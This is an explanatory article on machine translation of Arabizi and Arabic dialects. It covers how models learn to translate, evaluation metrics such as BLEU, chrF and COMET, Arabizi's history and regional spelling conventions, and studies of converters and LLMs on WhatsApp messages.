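# Unequal machine translation for Arabizi, dialects and low-resource languages

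## Standard languages, dialects and machine translation

Machine translation uses computers to convert text from one language into another. It works well between a few dozen languages with settled spelling and plenty of published text, and less well for dialects, informal writing and languages with little text online. One difficult case is a phone message such as *7abibi, ana fel matar*, meaning "My love, I'm at the airport". It is written in Arabizi, informal Arabic in Latin letters and numerals, where the 7 stands for a breathy "h" that English lacks.

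A translation program may mistake the message for a European language because it is written in Latin letters. Even if the program identifies the Arabic, *matar* is ambiguous. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* that this spelling can stand for "airport" or "rain", two words that Arabic script keeps apart. "I'm in the rain" is also a valid sentence. Arabizi has no fixed spelling either, so a program that handles *7abibi* may fail on *7bibi*.

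Many people now depend on machine translation. Google's own figures, published in April in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026), are around a trillion words a month, more than a billion monthly users and almost 250 languages. The trillion words include translation in Google's search engine and camera tool as well as the Translate app. Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report on those figures, points out that they exclude translation by DeepL, Microsoft and assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and cites a BBC estimate of $1.4 billion for direct sales of machine translation in 2025. Yao adds that Translate supports 95% of the world's population, but translation quality can still be poor for a supported language.

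### Standard languages, dialects and low-resource languages

A standard language is a variety with agreed spelling and grammar, which schools teach and governments and publishers use. A dialect is a regional or social variety, and millions of people may speak it every day even though it has no agreed spelling. Dialects also have grammar, but few institutions write in them, so translation programs have less text to learn from.

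This split is unusually sharp in Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) is the formal written language that Arab countries share, and it is nobody's mother tongue. People learn it at school and read or hear it in official documents, textbooks, newspapers and scripted news bulletins. At home and with friends they use a dialect. Linguists call this diglossia. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (Jon, Bondok and Bojar, 2026) describes substantial differences between dialects in vocabulary, sound and sentence structure, and considerable variation even within one country. The dialects of north-west Africa (Moroccan, Algerian, Tunisian, Libyan and Mauritanian) are called Maghrebi Arabic.

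Speakers also code-switch, which means using two or more languages within a conversation or a sentence, as when a Tunisian includes French in an Arabic message. Arabizi makes this easier because writers don't have to change keyboards partway through. Keleg and colleagues surveyed 189 Arabic speakers, and 11 of the 91 who left comments mentioned this convenience.

A low-resource language is one with little digital text, and especially little translated text, from which a model can learn, however many people speak it. Moroccan Arabic has about 31 million native speakers and 40 million speakers in total, more than many European national languages, yet Jon and colleagues class translation of the Arabic dialects as a low-resource problem. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) groups its test languages by available resources,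 and lists Estonian, with roughly a million speakers, as "medium" and Tamil, with some 80 million, as "low". It lists Arabic as "high", which is fair for MSA but would be misleading if applied to the message from the airport.

### How a machine learns to translate

Machine translation systems are traditionally trained on a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. For *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) assembled 33.9 million Chinese–English pairs from public sources, including 15.9 million from a United Nations corpus and 14.2 million from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web text. Dialects have far smaller collections. Jon and colleagues used MADAR, which aligns English and MSA with the dialects of 15 countries.

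A program built only for translation learns from such a corpus pair by pair. It first cuts both sentences into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are the units in which a model reads and writes text. It then takes in the source sentence and assigns a probability to every possible next token of the translation, given the tokens that the human translator had already written. For a source sentence $x$ and a human translation $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the model's internal numbers so as to raise

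$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x).$$

When a user later enters an untranslated sentence, the model builds a translation from the same probabilities, one token at a time. If the user's spelling never appeared in the pairs, the model can use only fragments.

A large language model (LLM) is a general text model that translates when a user instructs it to. It learns by predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. Most of that text is monolingual, but some of it happens to contain translations, such as bilingual web pages, which partly explains why LLMs can translate. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, examined the training text of PaLM, a Google LLM, and found over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. Removing this material made smaller models substantially worse at translation, but the effect shrank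 as models grew.

Qorib and colleagues tested this under tighter control. They trained a series of small LLMs (1.1 billion parameters) on mostly English text, varied the rest of the training data, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With no translated sentence pairs deliberately added, translation from English into Indonesian scored 2.49. Adding only Indonesian text gave 2.38. The most informative comparison arranged the same sentences in two ways. Placing each Indonesian sentence next to a random English one gave 1.98, while placing it next to its own translation gave 21.95. Saving the translated pairs for the end of training raised the score to 35.91. A version trained on pairs in only the English-to-Indonesian direction reached 44.19, close to the 44.64 scored by NLLB, a dedicated translation model from Meta.

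Some translation ability emerges with almost no parallel data. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with half of the text in English and no parallel data except what was included by accident. They tested 200 snapshots from training on single-word translation. Early on, the model mostly copied either the word it was given or an example in the prompt, and at the peak 56.3% of its outputs were copies. The first words it translated correctly were those that share tokens across languages. Copying also caused errors. When given the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken") to translate into French, the model copied the opening token *irr* and produced *irréparable*. It began to translate words with no tokens in common only after about 11 billion tokens of training. It was still a weak translator at the end, with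 an accuracy of 32.1%.

How a finished LLM does the job is the subject of Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*. They propose that the model converts the source sentence into an internal representation that its languages largely share, and then writes the target sentence from that representation. If so, skill in a language pair should follow from skill in each language separately. They tried to predict the BLEU score from source language $S$ to target language $T$ with

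$$t_{ST} = \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T + \beta_0,$$

where $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's scores on a general-knowledge quiz in each language. Across 18 languages this explained 74% of the variation for one model, Llama, and 51% for another, Aya. A further term for the combination of the two languages added next to nothing. The target language also mattered much more than the source, which suggests that writing a language is harder for these models than reading it, although the authors allow that BLEU itself may exaggerate the difference.

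Their most practical experiment concerned Xhosa, a South African language with little text online. They fine-tuned two existing models, training them further on a smaller, specific set of text. They trained one version of each model on Xhosa–English sentence pairs and another on unpaired text, four-fifths of it Xhosa. For Llama, the BLEU score from Xhosa into English rose from 16.84 to 24.88 with the pairs and to 24.81 with the unpaired text, which therefore achieved 99% of the gain. For a small version of Aya, unpaired text achieved 73% of the gain.

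This seems to contradict Qorib and colleagues, who found unpaired text nearly useless for translation into Indonesian. The most likely explanation is that Qorib and colleagues trained small models from scratch, whereas Brinton and colleagues started with models that could already translate and had probably been trained on many translations. Brinton and colleagues say that parallel data may be necessary at that earlier stage. Their result is still good news for languages with newspapers and books but few translations. It helps less with languages that people rarely write, and the Xhosa figures cover only translation into English.

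### How researchers score a translation

BLEU comes from Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, who in 2002 wanted a quick stand-in for human judges. It counts how many word sequences of length one to four (n-grams) in the machine's output also occur in a human reference translation. Each match counts only as often as the reference contains it. Otherwise an output of "the the the the the the the" would score full marks for single words against "The cat is on the mat"; with the cap it gets 2 out of 7. The full formula is

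$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that match, $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four shares, and the brevity penalty $BP$ stops a system from scoring well by leaving out everything difficult. Suppose the shares are 0.6, 0.4, 0.25 and 0.15 and the output is a tenth too short. The mean is 0.31, the penalty is 0.89, and BLEU is about 0.28, or 28 on the 0-to-100 scale now in common use.

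A BLEU score measures how closely a translation matches particular reference translations, not the percentage of the text that is right. In Papineni and colleagues' test, a human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. Jon and colleagues treat scores under 10 as a usual sign of an unusable translation. A variant called spBLEU counts sequences of tokens instead of sequences of words.

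BLEU gives no credit for a near miss. If the reference has *7abibi* and the output *7abebi*, the word simply fails to match. The score called chrF compares sequences of characters, up to six long, so that *7ab* still counts. It combines precision $P$, the share of the output's sequences that occur in the reference, with recall $R$, the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the output:

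$$\text{chrF} = (1 + \beta^2)\,\frac{P \cdot R}{\beta^2 P + R} = \frac{5PR}{4P + R} \quad \text{for } \beta = 2.$$

Higher scores are better, and with $\beta = 2$ recall weighs twice as much as precision, so missing material lowers the score more than extra material does. An output with $P = 60$ and $R = 50$ scores 51.7, while one with $P = 50$ and $R = 60$ scores 57.7. In *CHRF++*, Popović (2017) chose $\beta = 2$ because it matched human ratings better than 1 did, while 3 brought no clear gain and risked rewarding overlong sentences. The same paper introduced chrF++, which also counts single words and word pairs.

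In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a neural model on human ratings of past translations to predict the rating of a new one. The model takes the source sentence, the machine's output and a human reference, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares them to compute a score. On English-to-Lithuanian translation, BLEU picked the same better output of two as human judges in roughly 67% of cases, and the best version of COMET did so in 83%. That advantage does not carry over to Arabic dialects, where Jon and colleagues found that COMET largely favours MSA.

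All these scores approximate human judgement, especially of adequacy, which is how much of the source's meaning a translation keeps. In *A Large-Scale Study of Machine Translation in the Turkic Languages* (2021), bilingual speakers rated adequacy from 1 (meaningless) to 5 (all information retained) and rated fluency separately. Licht and colleagues argue that evaluation for low-resource languages should put meaning first, because output in these languages is often clumsy and it is more urgent to know whether the meaning survives. On their five-point scale, the pair "James voted for Biden" and "Biden voted for James" gets a 2, although both sentences use the same words. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which presented the NLLB model, adopted the scale for similar reasons.

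Some human raters are stricter than others, and each language pair needs different raters. Licht and colleagues therefore had all the raters also score a common set of English sentence pairs with known scores. If a rater averaged 3.2 on a set with a known average of 3.0, the researchers subtracted 0.2 from all of that rater's other scores.

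## How Arabizi is written

Arabizi began as a workaround for machines that could not display Arabic. Early internet software used ASCII, a character set whose 95 printable characters include no Arabic letters. When e-mail and chat rooms reached Arab countries in the 1990s, people typed their dialects with the Latin letters and numerals they had. Brabetz (2022) explains in *Arabizi*, a review of more than 30 studies, that nobody designed this way of writing. The name combines *Arabi* and *Englizi*, the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English".

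Mobile phones added a financial reason to write Arabic in Latin letters. A text message holds 140 bytes, which is enough for 160 characters from the basic Latin set, according to documentation from Twilio, a company that sells messaging services. A single character from another script switches the whole message to an encoding that uses two bytes per character and cuts the limit to 70. Yaghan (2008), who taught in Jordan, had a phone that accepted up to 760 characters per message in English but only 330 in Arabic, so long messages were cheaper in Latin letters.

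In 1880, the Arabist Wilhelm Spitta proposed writing Egyptian Arabic in Latin letters, and in 1943 Abdul Aziz Fahmi submitted a full scheme to a competition of the Academy of the Arabic Language in Cairo. Nationalists and religious critics opposed such schemes as attacks on Arab identity and on the script of the Quran. Yaghan thinks Arabizi met less resistance because it spread out of need, without a formal proposal, and because people used it mainly for slang and had no plan to replace the Arabic script.

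Unicode, the character standard that succeeded ASCII, includes Arabic, so the technical obstacle has mostly gone. But Arabizi had acquired social uses by then. *A funky language for teenzz to use* (Palfreyman and Al Khalil, 2003) found that instant-messaging users in the Gulf wrote it even when they could have used Arabic script. The young Egyptian professionals studied in *Language Choice Online* (Refaat, Warschauer and Zohry, 2006) wrote formal e-mails overwhelmingly in English, but often used romanised Egyptian Arabic in informal e-mails and chats.

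### Who still uses it, and why

The best recent evidence is a survey that Keleg and colleagues ran from June to August 2025. They recruited respondents by snowball sampling through social media, research mailing lists and personal contacts. Researchers and students are therefore over-represented among the 189 respondents, and the results don't describe whole populations. The analysis concentrates on the 144 respondents from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Morocco and Tunisia.

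Besides the convenience of mixing languages without changing keyboards, the most common practical reason for using Arabizi was speed. Of the 91 people who left comments, 13 said they typed faster in Arabizi, ten found it useful for informal texting, and eight mentioned readers who can't read Arabic script, such as some Arabs in the diaspora. Others said that technology still misaligns messages that mix Arabic and Latin script. A few mentioned that some Arabic keyboards lack the extra letters used in North African dialects.

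The most frequent comment, made by fifteen people, expressed a fear that Arabizi erodes proficiency in Arabic and cultural identity. Others complained that it has no standard, that older people can't read it, or that Arabic keyboards are now everywhere. Such worries date back to at least 2011, when a student said in an Arab News report that she wrote only Arabic or English online because she cared about "protecting my mother language". *Arabizi popularity threatening Arabic proficiency among native speakers, experts warn* (Ghazal, 2014) quotes a 25-year-old Jordanian charity employee who found Arabizi more convenient than Arabic and whose English was "not very good".

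People who criticize Arabizi often use it too. Ten of the fifteen respondents who feared for Arabic also considered Arabizi useful in limited contexts, and one typed Arabic only in Arabizi.

Across the five countries, more respondents had reduced their use of Arabizi since they began texting than had increased it. The decline is clearest in Egypt, where ten respondents had given it up, compared with one or none in each of the other countries. Another eight Egyptians had never used it. Most Algerians and most Egyptians agreed that Arabizi is useful only in limited contexts, yet the Algerians kept writing it, so opinion alone doesn't explain Egypt's decline. Algerians and Lebanese tended to reply in whichever script the other person had used, while Egyptians tended to use Arabic script either way.

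Arabizi was much more common in a collection of Egyptian text messages and chats described a decade earlier in *Transliteration of Arabizi into Arabic Orthography* (Bies, Song and colleagues, 2014). Of its 1,503 conversations, 66% were entirely in Arabizi and only 15% entirely in Arabic script. Only 26 people contributed, so the collection can't establish a national rate, but the contrast is consistent with a real decline. Evidence against a decline comes from a 2024 thesis by Muhammad Wafa, cited by Keleg and colleagues, which found Arabizi in wide use among Egyptians aged 17 to 23. Keleg and colleagues' own survey mostly represents people aged 24 to 44.

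### Letters and numerals

Arabizi writers represent an Arabic letter by copying either its sound or its shape. Where English or French has a similar sound, they normally use the Latin letter, such as *b* for ب. Their choice of letter depends partly on local pronunciation. Egyptians pronounce ج like the *g* in "go" and write *g*, while Lebanese, Moroccans and Tunisians mostly write *j* and Algerians write *j* or *dj*. The choice also depends on which European language people know best. Egyptians usually write ش, the sound at the start of "ship", as *sh*, while North Africans west of Egypt usually write *ch*, as in French.

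Writers often represent sounds that English and French lack with a numeral that looks like the Arabic letter. For example, they use 3 for ع, a consonant from deep in the throat, because the numeral is roughly a mirror image of the letter. Several Arabic letters differ only by a dot, which an apostrophe can represent, so غ becomes *3'*. Yaghan notes one exception. Writers use 5 for خ because the Arabic word for "five", *khamsa*, begins with that letter. Seventeen Egyptians in the survey by Keleg and colleagues spelled the word *5amsa*.

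The table combines spellings from Yaghan's letter list with those that Keleg and colleagues collected.

| Arabic letter | Approximate sound | Common Arabizi | What the writer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ع | Throat consonant with no English equivalent | 3 | Shape |
| ح | Breathy "h" | 7, h | Shape (7) or nearest sound (h) |
| ء | The catch in "uh-oh" | 2 | Shape |
| خ | "ch" in Scottish "loch" | 5, 7', kh | Name of the number (5), shape (7') or sound (kh) |
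| غ | Similar to a French "r" | gh, 3', 8 | Sound (gh) or shape (3'); 8 is a regional habit |
| ق | "k" from far back in the mouth, with regional variants | 9, q, 2, k, g | Shape (9) or local sound (the rest) |
| ج | "g" or "j", depending on the country | g, j, dj | Sound |
| ش | "sh" | sh, ch | Sound, in English or French spelling |

Writers also use a few abbreviations. Yaghan's students in Jordan wrote @ for the plural ending *-aat* and 8 for the verb ending *-eet*, presumably because the ending sounds like the English "eight". They also used capital letters, which Arabic script lacks, for shouting.

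### Many spellings for one word, and many words for one spelling

Vowels cause much of the variation. Arabic script normally omits short vowels, but Arabizi writers may include them, which shows a dialect's pronunciation more fully. Writers also drop vowels, including long ones, and choose freely between *i* and *e* or between *o*, *u* and *ou*, so *7abibi* can also be written *7abebe*. Yaghan's students said that omitting a vowel depended on the reader, how clear the context was and how many characters the message allowed.

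These choices can give a single word dozens of spellings. For *An Algerian Arabic-French Code-Switched Corpus*, Cotterell, Renduchintala and colleagues gathered 339,504 reader comments from the website of Echorouk, an Algerian newspaper, and found 69 spellings of *inshallah* ("God willing"). About 70% of the distinct word forms in the comments occurred only once, partly because of spelling mistakes, abbreviations and letters repeated for emphasis, as in *bitawfiiiiiiiiiiiiiiiiik* ("good luck"). Most forms appear too rarely for a program trained on such text to learn much about them.

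The opposite problem is that one spelling can represent several words, as *matar* does. Each *a* may be a long vowel, which Arabic script includes, or a short one, which it omits. The *t* may be either ت or the heavier ط. That gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ possible strings in Arabic script. Most of them are not everyday words, but مطر ("rain") and مطار ("airport") both are, and readers can tell which is meant only from context. Many people also write *h* for both ه and ح, and *th* can stand for three Arabic letters.

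An Arabizi word can also look exactly like a foreign one. Bies and colleagues give the example of *mesh*, which is an English noun and also the Egyptian word for "not". A program that treats the Egyptian word as the English one loses the negation and may reverse the meaning of the sentence. Loanwords make the two languages even harder to tell apart, because some Egyptians spell English words as they pronounce them, writing *lozar* for "loser" and *beace* for "peace".

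Keleg and colleagues measured spelling variation more systematically by asking respondents to write everyday words from their own dialects in Arabizi. The resulting lexicon, VARabiziLex, has 210 words, with 40 to 45 for each of five dialects, and an average of 20.8 transliterations per word. Many of these were identical, and the number of distinct spellings per word averaged 3.8 for Lebanese, 5.1 for Moroccan, 5.3 for Egyptian, 6.2 for Tunisian and 6.6 for Algerian Arabic. The Lebanese figure is probably low partly because fewer people answered, giving 13.3 transliterations per word compared with 28.8 for Tunisian. Algerian spelling seems unusually varied, since Algerian words had more distinct spellings than Tunisian words despite far fewer answers.

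Some words are spelled much more consistently than others. All 25 Egyptian transliterations of the word for "question" were *so2al*, while Algerians spelled "neighbourhood park" in at least 18 ways. People who write Arabizi therefore have strong spelling habits even though it has no rules, and a program could learn those habits if they were the same everywhere.

### Regional conventions

The most common Arabizi spellings in the lexicon differ by country. The word رقيق, which means "thin" or "delicate", is usually *r9i9* in Algeria and Morocco (14 of 21 Moroccan transliterations) and *r2i2* in Lebanon (8 of 14). Algerians and Moroccans often write the letter ق as 9, which resembles it. Lebanese speakers usually pronounce ق like ء, the catch in "uh-oh", so they write both letters as 2.

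| | Algeria | Morocco | Tunisia | Egypt | Lebanon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ق | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2, q | 2 |
| خ | kh | kh | 5, kh | 5 | kh, 5 |
| ج | j, dj | j | j | g | j |
| ش | ch | ch | ch | sh | sh |
| Letter that 8 represents | ه | ه | غ | غ | غ |

The last row shows a minority habit, since most people in all five countries write غ as *gh* and ه as *h*. Only a few Algerian transliterations and two Moroccan ones used 8 for ه. These cases still matter because 8 represents two unrelated consonants, and a reader can't tell from the numeral alone which one the writer meant.

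If a program trained mainly on Algerian messages, in which *8reb* means "to escape", applies the same convention to the Lebanese *8arib* ("strange"), it reads *harib*, which is close to the Arabic for "fleeing". The numeral 9 can also be misread. In Yaghan's Jordanian list it represents ص, a heavy "s", as it does in the headline of Bashraheel (2008), *9aba7 2l5air! Texting, Arab style*, in the Saudi newspaper Arab News. The greeting means "good morning". A program trained on Moroccan spelling would read the first word with a ق and get the consonants of a word for "ugly". Both mistakes produce plausible Arabic, so the program may not detect them.

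Egyptians write the letter ق differently depending on the word. Of 25 Egyptian transliterations of *bet2ol* ("she says"), 23 had a 2 for ق, but none of the 25 for *qanoon* ("law") did, because Egyptians keep the "q" sound in some formal words. A fixed table for each country would therefore make mistakes, so a program also has to learn how people spell particular words.

Readers can often tell a writer's country from spelling alone. Keleg and colleagues tested this with a second dataset, VARabiziCues, which contains 189 sentences from tweets (coincidentally the same as the number of survey respondents). They chose sentences that were valid in at least two of the five countries and contained no country-specific words. Two people from each country transliterated the sentences that were valid in their dialect, and the ten then judged whether each version could have come from someone from their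 own country.

Most judges accepted over 90% of the versions from their own country, though some Algerians and Tunisians hesitated. The judges also usually recognised when a version came from another country. There were only two people per country, and they also judged their own spellings, so the results are better evidence that regional cues exist than of how reliably people in general detect them.

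Neighbouring countries were harder to tell apart. Algeria and Morocco shared 46 sentences, and the two Algerian judges attributed between 37 and 41 of each Moroccan writer's versions to their own country. One Moroccan judge correctly rejected most of the Algerian versions, while the other accepted most of those by at least one Algerian writer. Cotterell and colleagues had already doubted that a single general-purpose tool would be enough for deromanisation, the conversion of Arabizi into Arabic script, and recommended collecting romanised text from each dialect. Using separate tools would still require identifying the dialect of each message, and a short message may contain no 8, 9 or *ch* to help.

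## How machines translate Arabizi

A program can convert an Arabizi message into Arabic script (deromanisation) and pass the result to an ordinary Arabic translation model, or it can translate the Latin letters directly. Conversion uses what the model has learned from Arabic text, but a mistake in conversion usually causes a mistake in translation. Direct translation avoids that risk and keeps the vowels that Arabic script omits. However, it works only if the model was trained on text that resembles the message.

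### Converting to Arabic script first

*An Arabizi-English Social Media Statistical Machine Translation System* (2014) describes what May, Benjira and Echihabi believed was the first complete system of its kind. Microsoft's Bing Translator didn't seem to handle Arabizi, and Google Translate handled it only when a user typed it letter by letter. The researchers knew of no substantial collection of Arabizi with English translations, so they couldn't train a direct translator. Instead, they added an Arabizi converter to an existing translator for informal Arabic, concentrating on Egyptian Arabic.

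The converter relies on a table of Latin letter sequences, the Arabic letters they may represent and the probability of each match. For the first version, a native Arabic speaker wrote 83 pairs by hand. Such probabilities are hard to estimate by intuition. For example, the speaker gave *th* an equal chance of being ث (as in "bath") or ذ (as in "father"), although ث is more likely. The speaker also always mapped *sh* to ش, but it is occasionally an "s" followed by an "h".

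For the second version, the researchers learned the table from 863 words written in both scripts. They used software that normally matches words in translated sentences, but gave it words instead of sentences and letters instead of words. This produced 3,138 pairs of up to four letters on each side. The longer pairs capture context, so the converter learns, for example, to drop the short vowel in *3an*, which becomes عن with a probability of 0.92. The third version kept only the learned pairs with one or two Latin letters and added the expert's rules for dropping vowels.

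A character language model then judges whether the result looks like Arabic. It estimates the probability of each letter from the four before it, and the researchers trained it on 5.4 million words of Arabic. They avoided a model of whole words because it would have "corrected" unfamiliar names into familiar words. If the converter cuts an Arabizi word into pieces $z_1, \dots, z_k$ and replaces them with Arabic pieces $a_1, \dots, a_k$, which together contain the letters $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score of that reading is in essence

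$$\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid z_i) \;\times\; \prod_{j=1}^{m} P(c_j \mid c_{j-4}, \dots, c_{j-1}).$$

The word *matar*, which can mean "airport" or "rain", shows why both parts matter. Both meanings are spelled with ط, but the learned table gives *t* a probability of 0.84 of being ت and only 0.16 of being ط. If the converter used only these probabilities and dropped both vowels, it would write متر, which means "metre". For the converter to choose ط instead, the character model would have to rate that spelling more than $0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25$ times as likely as the one with ت. Even then, the model couldn't tell whether the writer meant "airport" or "rain", because it uses only letters.

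The system can postpone such decisions by having the converter pass on several readings with their probabilities, including the original Latin spelling. The translation step then chooses between them using the surrounding words. May and colleagues give the example of *men*, which is an English noun and also the Arabic word for "from". It is English in a message about the film *The Monuments Men* and Arabic in *Howa nas kteer men el skool ray7een?* ("Are there many people from school going?"). A converter that output only one reading would often get one of these wrong.

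The researchers compared the versions on the sentence *isa akher elesbo3 ele gay*, which means "God willing, by the end of next week". The table shows each version's English output and its BLEU scores on two sets of Egyptian messages.

| Conversion | English output | BLEU, test 1 | BLEU, test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | god akher elesbo3 fear gay | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Expert's table | asa elesbo akher3 for coming | 9.6 | 5.8 |
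| Expert's table and character model | sa at the end of the week, but is coming | 12.0 | 8.9 |
| Learned table and character model | god at the end of the week to come. | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Combined table and character model | god at the end of the week to come. | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| By a person | god willing, the end of next week. | 18.4 | 17.9 |

Without conversion, the translator copied most of the words unchanged, including *gay*, which is Egyptian for "coming". It produced "god" because its training data contained a little Arabizi, including *isa*, a chat abbreviation of *inshallah*, and "fear" because of an accidental match with *ele*. The expert's table recovered "coming", and the character model recovered "the end of the week". None of these converters could expand abbreviations, so the last two automatic versions also misread *isa*. The translation step then used the Latin spelling instead,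 which gave "god" without "willing". The writer had also left an "l" out of *ele*, and the converters didn't restore it, so the word was translated as "to".

Test 2 is the better measure of conversion, because almost 98% of its tokens contain Latin letters, compared with 78% in test 1. The best converter raised the BLEU score from 3.7 to 13.4, while human conversion raised it to 17.9. The converter therefore achieved about two-thirds of the possible gain, and its mistakes account for the remaining 4.5 points. Even with human conversion, which removes the problem of Latin letters, the score is low because the translator has difficulty with informal Egyptian and BLEU is strict about wording.

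May and colleagues also tested 3arrib, a converter that Al-Badrashiny and colleagues had built with a hand-made analyser of Egyptian word forms and 32 special cases, including *isa*. Its output was translated as "god willing, the end of the coming week". When the researchers scored the converted Arabic on test 2, 3arrib had a BLEU score of 51.0 and their own converter 8.0. The scores for the final English were much closer, at 14.8 and 13.4. The comparison of the converted Arabic favoured 3arrib, because annotators had made the reference conversions by correcting its output. Egyptian also has many spellings in Arabic script, so a converter can lose points for a spelling that the translator can translate correctly.

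*A Simple but Effective Approach to Improve Arabizi-to-English Statistical Machine Translation* (van der Wees, Bisazza and Monz, 2016) showed that a converter could work without an Arabic-speaking expert. The converter used a letter table from Wikipedia to generate every possible Arabic spelling of each word, sometimes hundreds. It then removed spellings missing from a 200,000-word vocabulary, which left about five to ten, and chose among these with a model of three-word sequences. It got about half of the words wrong. Adding word pairs from some 10,000 messages that people had converted by hand reduced the error rate to 26% on one test set and 28% on another.

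Halving the errors improved the translations only a little. On the first test set, BLEU rose from 7.46 to 8.68, compared with 9.03 for human conversion. On the second, it rose from 9.42 to 10.32, which was higher than the 9.89 for human conversion. Van der Wees and colleagues attribute this higher score to the English words in the messages. People had converted those into Arabic script too, so "did you have fun" reached the translator as an unknown string and came out as "against". The automatic converter found no matching Arabic word and left the English unchanged. Human conversion is therefore not a strict upper limit on translation quality for messages that mix languages.

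Both systems used Egyptian or general Arabic resources, and a converter built for one dialect may not work for another. *LinTO Audio and Textual Datasets to Train and Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), which describes a Tunisian collection, reports that existing converters performed well on MSA but were unsuitable for Tunisian, so the researchers corrected the automatic output. People who want help typing Arabic have similar trouble. In the survey by Keleg and colleagues, one respondent living abroad had switched from the typing tool Yamli to ChatGPT, "which sometimes gets it right".

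### Translating directly

Direct translation needs examples of Arabizi, which can be generated from text in Arabic script. Jayossi (2023), in *Machine Translation of Arabic Dialects*, took dialect sentences that already had English translations and converted them from Arabic script to Latin letters. Fine-tuning an existing multilingual model with additional data of this kind improved its translation of Arabizi. However, a program's Latin spellings are likely to be more regular than those of real writers.

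LLMs made direct translation much easier to try, since a user can paste in a message. In *Arabizi vs LLMs*, Al Almaoui, Bouillon and Hengchen (2025) tested how well LLMs do this, after a client asked Hengchen's company whether short Arabizi texts could be translated well enough to get the gist. They recruited 31 Arabic speakers, who shared WhatsApp conversations with friends aged 20 to 35. The test set, AladdinBench, has 671 segments: 268 from Lebanon, 159 from Egypt and 244 from Algeria. A professional translator wrote English and MSA reference translations of each segment.

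The seven models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.3, Gemma 2, Mistral Large and Jais, a model built for Arabic and English. The researchers told each model to act as a professional translator, named the dialect and gave it zero, one or two examples. They wrote every prompt in both English and Arabic, and the English prompts generally worked better.

GPT-4o was the best model, followed by Gemini. With no example, GPT-4o's BLEU score was 17.4 into English and 8.4 into MSA. One example raised these scores to 20.2 and 10.1, and a second made little difference. Although Jais specialises in Arabic, it scored about 2 into English and under 1 into MSA, and it often added anger or violence to neutral messages.

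The examples may have helped partly by showing the models what kind of answer to give. With no example, Claude's English output needed 150 word edits for every 100 words of the reference translation, so it must often have been much longer than the reference. With one example, the figure fell to 97.

Llama rendered the Egyptian *almatar da* ("this airport") as المطر ("the rain") followed by да in Cyrillic letters. Al Almaoui and colleagues give this as an example of Llama's tendency to switch scripts, but the model also chose the wrong meaning of *matar*. It evidently gave more weight to the sound of *da* than to the Arabic sentence around it.

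The average scores, across all models, prompts and both target languages, differed considerably by dialect:

| Source | Segments | Average words per segment | Foreign or mixed words | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 159 | 7.3 | 3% | 9.65 | 34.64 |
| Lebanon | 268 | 4.0 | 10% | 7.52 | 26.59 |
| Algeria | 244 | 4.8 | 11% | 4.24 | 23.21 |

The researchers suggest that models were trained on more Egyptian, which is prominent in Arab media, and that Algerian is harder because it mixes in French, Berber and Spanish. Algerian Arabizi can look very different from Levantine, the group that includes Lebanese. "I want to talk to you about something" can be *badde e7kik bi mawdu3* in Levantine but *rani hab nahdar m3ak f wahd sujet* in Algerian, which uses the French word *sujet*.

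Foreign and mixed words were almost equally common in the Lebanese and Algerian sets, so code-switching doesn't explain the gap between them in this test. The models' familiarity with each dialect is a plausible explanation, but the study didn't measure it. The three sets also contain different conversations, and the Egyptian segments were longer, which gave the models more context for ambiguous words. The BLEU scores therefore don't isolate the effect of dialect.

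Human ratings support part of the ranking. Two professional translators rated the adequacy of one randomly chosen output per segment in each target language, from 1 (no meaning kept) to 5 (all meaning kept).

| Source | Into English, rater 1 | Into English, rater 2 | Into MSA, rater 1 | Into MSA, rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | 2.20 | 2.43 | 2.36 | 2.66 |
| Egypt | 2.08 | 2.68 | 2.50 | 2.89 |
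| Algeria | 1.85 | 2.32 | 2.23 | 2.34 |

Algerian came last for both raters and both target languages. Egyptian came first in three of the four columns, but rater 1 preferred the English translations from Lebanese. The ratings are therefore much stronger evidence that Algerian was the hardest to translate than that Egyptian was the easiest.

The average human ratings fall between 1.85 and 2.89, on a scale where 2 means "little meaning" and 3 means "much meaning". The researchers nevertheless conclude that LLMs are a viable way to get the gist of Arabizi. That may be true of GPT-4o, but the averages combine good and bad models, and the paper doesn't report human ratings for each model separately.

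### English or Modern Standard Arabic

Al Almaoui and colleagues also claim that output was consistently better in English than in MSA, on all metrics. Their evidence doesn't support this. GPT-4o's BLEU score was twice as high in English, but BLEU scores aren't comparable across target languages. Arabic attaches words such as "and", "will" and "it" to the verb, so وسيكتبونها is a single word meaning "and they will write it". If a translation leaves out "and", the English still matches four words out of five, while the Arabic matches none.

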